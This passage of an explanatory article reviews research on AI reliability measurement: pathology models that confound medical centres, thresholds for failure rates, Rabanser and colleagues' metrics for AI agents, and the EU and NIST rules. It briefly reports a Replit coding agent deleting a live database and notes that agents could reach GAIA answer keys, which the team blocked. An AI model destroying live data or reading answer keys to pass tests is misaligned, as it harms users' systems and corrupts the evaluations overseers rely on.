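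*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (de Jong et al., 2025) examined ten publicly available models and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from. The centre was easier to predict from the models' internal representations than the type of cancer was. This also affected diagnosis. When a classifier built on one of these models chose the wrong type of cancer, the researchers could trace the error to images of other types from the same centre, so the classifier was in effect mistaking the look of a centre's images for signs of a disease.

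*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark paper on prostate cancer, describes a later analysis of 20 such models by Kömen and colleagues. Models trained on more data tended to be more robust (correlation 0.692), but none was fully robust. Standardising stain colours and correcting the models' representations for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of accuracy, even in combination. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training of ten models to make them more robust, with tests on images from 34 centres.

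The pathology results support both halves of the CSET post. More pre-training seems to help a model with hospitals it has not seen, as Valentin and Toner hoped, but a developer cannot assume that it will.

### From other datasets to actual use

All these studies used stored images, and progress does not always carry over even from one stored dataset to another. Corso and colleagues cite Fang and colleagues (2023), who asked whether better results on ImageNet led to better results on datasets from practical applications. This held for early model designs but not for those that came after VGG, a network from 2014. Later gains came largely from pre-training on large datasets. This finding is closer to Valentin and Toner's question than a correlation between two laboratory metrics is, but it still does not show whether a better model leads to better decisions in a clinic.

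Valentin and Toner reach that conclusion by treating real-world performance as one more metric, but it is not separate from the others in the way calibration is from resistance to attack. A conservation project that installs new cameras needs accurate labels for the photographs they take, and the shifted test in iWildCam measures something very close to that. How much a better score helps in practice depends on how closely the test resembles the intended use.

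Improving one metric can still be useful even if it correlates only weakly with another. For example, if a clinic sends low-confidence images to a specialist, improving only the model's calibration, such as through temperature scaling, could help because more of the doubtful cases might reach the specialist.

Weak correlations mean that a regulator cannot assume an untested quality is acceptable because the tested ones are. But the Stanford correlations do not show whether a higher-scoring model would do better in real use. To find out, researchers would have to use an older model and a higher-scoring one in the same setting and compare the results.

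## What would better measurement require, and how far has it come?

Comparing an old model with a higher-scoring one in a real clinic would show which does better, but not whether either is good enough. Corso and colleagues set no target thresholds because tolerable failure rates vary so much between fields, and they list the lack of thresholds as a limitation of their study.

Better measurement also requires showing that a system meets its threshold. By a standard statistical rule, if a system works n times in a row, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. To confirm aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. For a model that should fail at most once in 1,000 cases, they would need about 3,000 consecutive successes on cases typical of its intended use.

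Corso and colleagues suggest finding the thresholds through "challenge problems", realistic tasks in which the model is an essential part of a larger system. Researchers could design the rest of the system as they liked, and their designs would show how reliable the model has to be. Suppose a hospital accepts one missed tumour in 1,000, and a pathologist who rechecks every image catches nine in ten of the tumours the model misses. The model could then miss at most one in 100. If the pathologist tends to overlook the same tumours as the model, the model would have to miss fewer. Ordinary benchmarks test the model alone, so they can't show how reliable it has to be as part of a system.

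Corso and colleagues found that pre-training often helped, but they don't know why. They mention early evidence that some pre-trained image models learn where one object ends and another begins, and they ask which combinations of pre-training data, architecture and task work best. The CSET post's question of which failures more pre-training can fix also remains open. Until researchers can explain the benefit, a developer has to test for it again on each new task.

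Valentin and Toner advise choosing tests based on how a system will be used. This is harder to do for a chatbot or coding assistant, because people use it for purposes its developer never listed.

In its 2023 *Call for research ideas*, CSET's grants programme asked how feasible it would be to assure general-purpose systems in "open-ended domains". Existing methods mostly suited traditional software or autonomous systems with specific tasks in specific environments. The programme asked, for instance, whether invented facts and vulnerability to altered inputs were temporary problems or fundamental weaknesses. It also welcomed arguments that general-purpose systems were no harder to assure than specialised ones.

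The programme gave low priority to work on narrow uses or on raising scores on existing safety or trustworthiness benchmarks, unless applicants could explain what the results meant for general-purpose systems.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

The closest recent successor to the Stanford study concerns AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed four aspects of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and divided them into twelve metrics:

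| Aspect | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm could result? | Compliance, severity of harm |

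The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The final version, for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), covers 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over 24 months. The researchers tested them on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires skills such as web browsing and handling files. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. In these tasks, agents change bookings or issue refunds.

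The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. For outcome consistency, the researchers took the share of successful attempts, p, and calculated:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)², averaged over all tasks

A task's consistency score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five. Two agents can both be right 80% of the time and still differ in consistency. One might always solve the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fail the other 20, which gives it a consistency of 1. The other might succeed four times out of five on every task, which gives it a consistency of 0.36. A company could avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it couldn't do this with the second, which sometimes fails on any task.

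The preprint's formula for outcome consistency wrongly gave a task zero whenever its five results were not identical. The team corrected it after four readers spotted the mistake, so the 30% to 75% range in the original announcement is out of date. The corrected scores on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, run from 0.55 to 0.87, though the team also added newer models and repaired its test software.

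The robustness metrics resemble the Stanford ratio:

robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1

In one test, the team made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 0.2. In others, it changed the format of the data or reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Most agents handled tool faults and new formats well, but rewording caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. As in the Stanford study, the ratio can make an agent that is often wrong look better than it is.

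### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately so that good results elsewhere cannot hide a rare but serious failure. They found that accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months while reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where tasks are more open-ended.

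The dashboard lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. These four agents show how the scores can diverge:

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Robustness | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
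| Most robust | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The least accurate agent is fairly consistent, mostly because it fails so often.

Accuracy and overall reliability are correlated across the 15 agents on the dashboard, with an R² of 0.84. An agent that is 10 percentage points more accurate typically scores about 0.03 higher on reliability. The sample is small, and several of the agents come from the same product line, but the relation is much stronger than almost any in the Stanford study. The Stanford team removed differences between groups of models before calculating its correlations, while the dashboard figure includes them.

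Part of the relation comes from the way the team measures predictability. After each task, the agent rates its confidence that it succeeded. The predictability score is based on the Brier score:

predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, its predictability and calibration scores both equal its accuracy. It could go from 50% to 80% accuracy and gain 0.30 on both scores without getting any better at predicting when it will fail. These two metrics therefore depend on accuracy when agents are overconfident, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. Predictability also varies most between agents, from 0.43 to 0.84, so it has a large influence on the overall ranking.

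Discrimination avoids this problem. It is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Princeton University's *Key Findings* reports that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has not improved consistently and has in some cases got worse. Discrimination generally rose on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

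The most accurate agent in the table has a discrimination score of only 0.54. A user can tell roughly from its confidence how often it succeeds overall, but gets almost no help in deciding which answers to check. That is a serious defect in a system that is supposed to pass difficult cases to a person, and a developer who looked only at calibration would miss it. This is good evidence for Valentin and Toner's narrower point that one reliability metric cannot substitute for another.

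Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust, but smaller ones were often equally or more consistent. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so they vary more from one attempt to the next.

### How far to trust these results

In *New Paper*, their announcement of the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give three reasons why they could be wrong. One is that the choice of metrics is partly subjective. They chose the metrics before running the experiments so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

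Another is that reliability may stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, since users might tolerate even unpredictable errors if only 1% of results were wrong. The researchers disagree for cases where an agent works alone and mistakes have serious consequences. They think accuracy would then have to reach somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for that. Neither benchmark could confirm accuracy that high. Even a perfect score on the 165 GAIA tasks would only rule out failure rates above about 1.8%, and only for similar tasks.

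Reliability could be improving fast even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend at the time of the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The researchers expect progress to slow because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they offer no data on this.

How much more slowly reliability improves than accuracy also depends on how one measures progress. Between the least and the most accurate agent on the dashboard, the error rate falls by about three quarters, from 83.3% to 20.0%, while the gap between the reliability score and a perfect 1 falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15. Reliability still lags on this measure, but less than when one compares the raw scores.

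Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. An agent that correctly solves a task and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks improved predictability for almost every agent. On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a file in the test software or in online copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before producing the final results.

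The newest models in the final version include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The general pattern held, as accuracy jumped while reliability rose much less. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. These results may not apply to the stronger models companies have since released. The team also used only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and different software could change the results.

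Rabanser and colleagues' tests are closer to real use than the Stanford team's, since their agents browse the web and handle simulated customers. They also match their metrics to three real failures, including one in which a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database. They argue that tests like theirs could have revealed each weakness beforehand. But they matched the metrics to the failures after the fact and did not test the products involved, so nobody yet knows how well the metrics predict such failures.

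They recommend that companies set minimum scores before letting an agent work without supervision, and accept lower scores where a person checks the output. They don't say what the minimum scores should be, so the gap that Corso and colleagues identified remains.

### What the rules ask for

European law treats reliability as several properties. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. Providers' instructions for use must list each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Robustness covers resistance to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a provider might achieve with backup systems. Cybersecurity includes protection against deliberately altered inputs.

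Article 15 sets no minimum scores and does not mention calibration or out-of-distribution detection. A provider could therefore report high accuracy without saying whether the system's confidence scores are trustworthy.

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for separate specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They missed the original April 2025 deadline and were still working on the standards that November, when the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

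In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST opened a draft, AI 800-2, to public comment from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The draft is for people who test language models and agents, and covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST wrote it mainly for measuring capabilities but noted that many of the practices also suit other qualities, such as robustness.

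Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by the team behind the agent study, objects to this emphasis. It points out that NIST's own risk framework treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of trustworthy AI, and asks NIST to make consistency, robustness, predictability and safety standard objectives alongside capability. NIST's draft treats the number of attempts per task largely as a trade-off between cost and statistical certainty. The comment asks for repeated attempts to be a basic requirement, because a single attempt cannot show whether an agent is consistent. It also asks for testers to record how confident an agent is in its answers, which the draft omits.

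In July 2026, government AI institutes were still using the initial draft as a reference. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on it with advice for outside testers. The network, whose ten members include the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States, tells testers to measure each component of a quality separately. This fits the view of reliability as several properties, but the guidance does not cover agent reliability and refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues, among others. It also warns that automated testing can lead testers to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they want to know.

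Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, is closer to Valentin and Toner's advice to choose tests by use. It offers organisations a four-stage method for building their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST accepted comments until 6 October 2026. An organisation that follows the method can test for the qualities it needs for its own use, but it still has to decide what counts as good enough.
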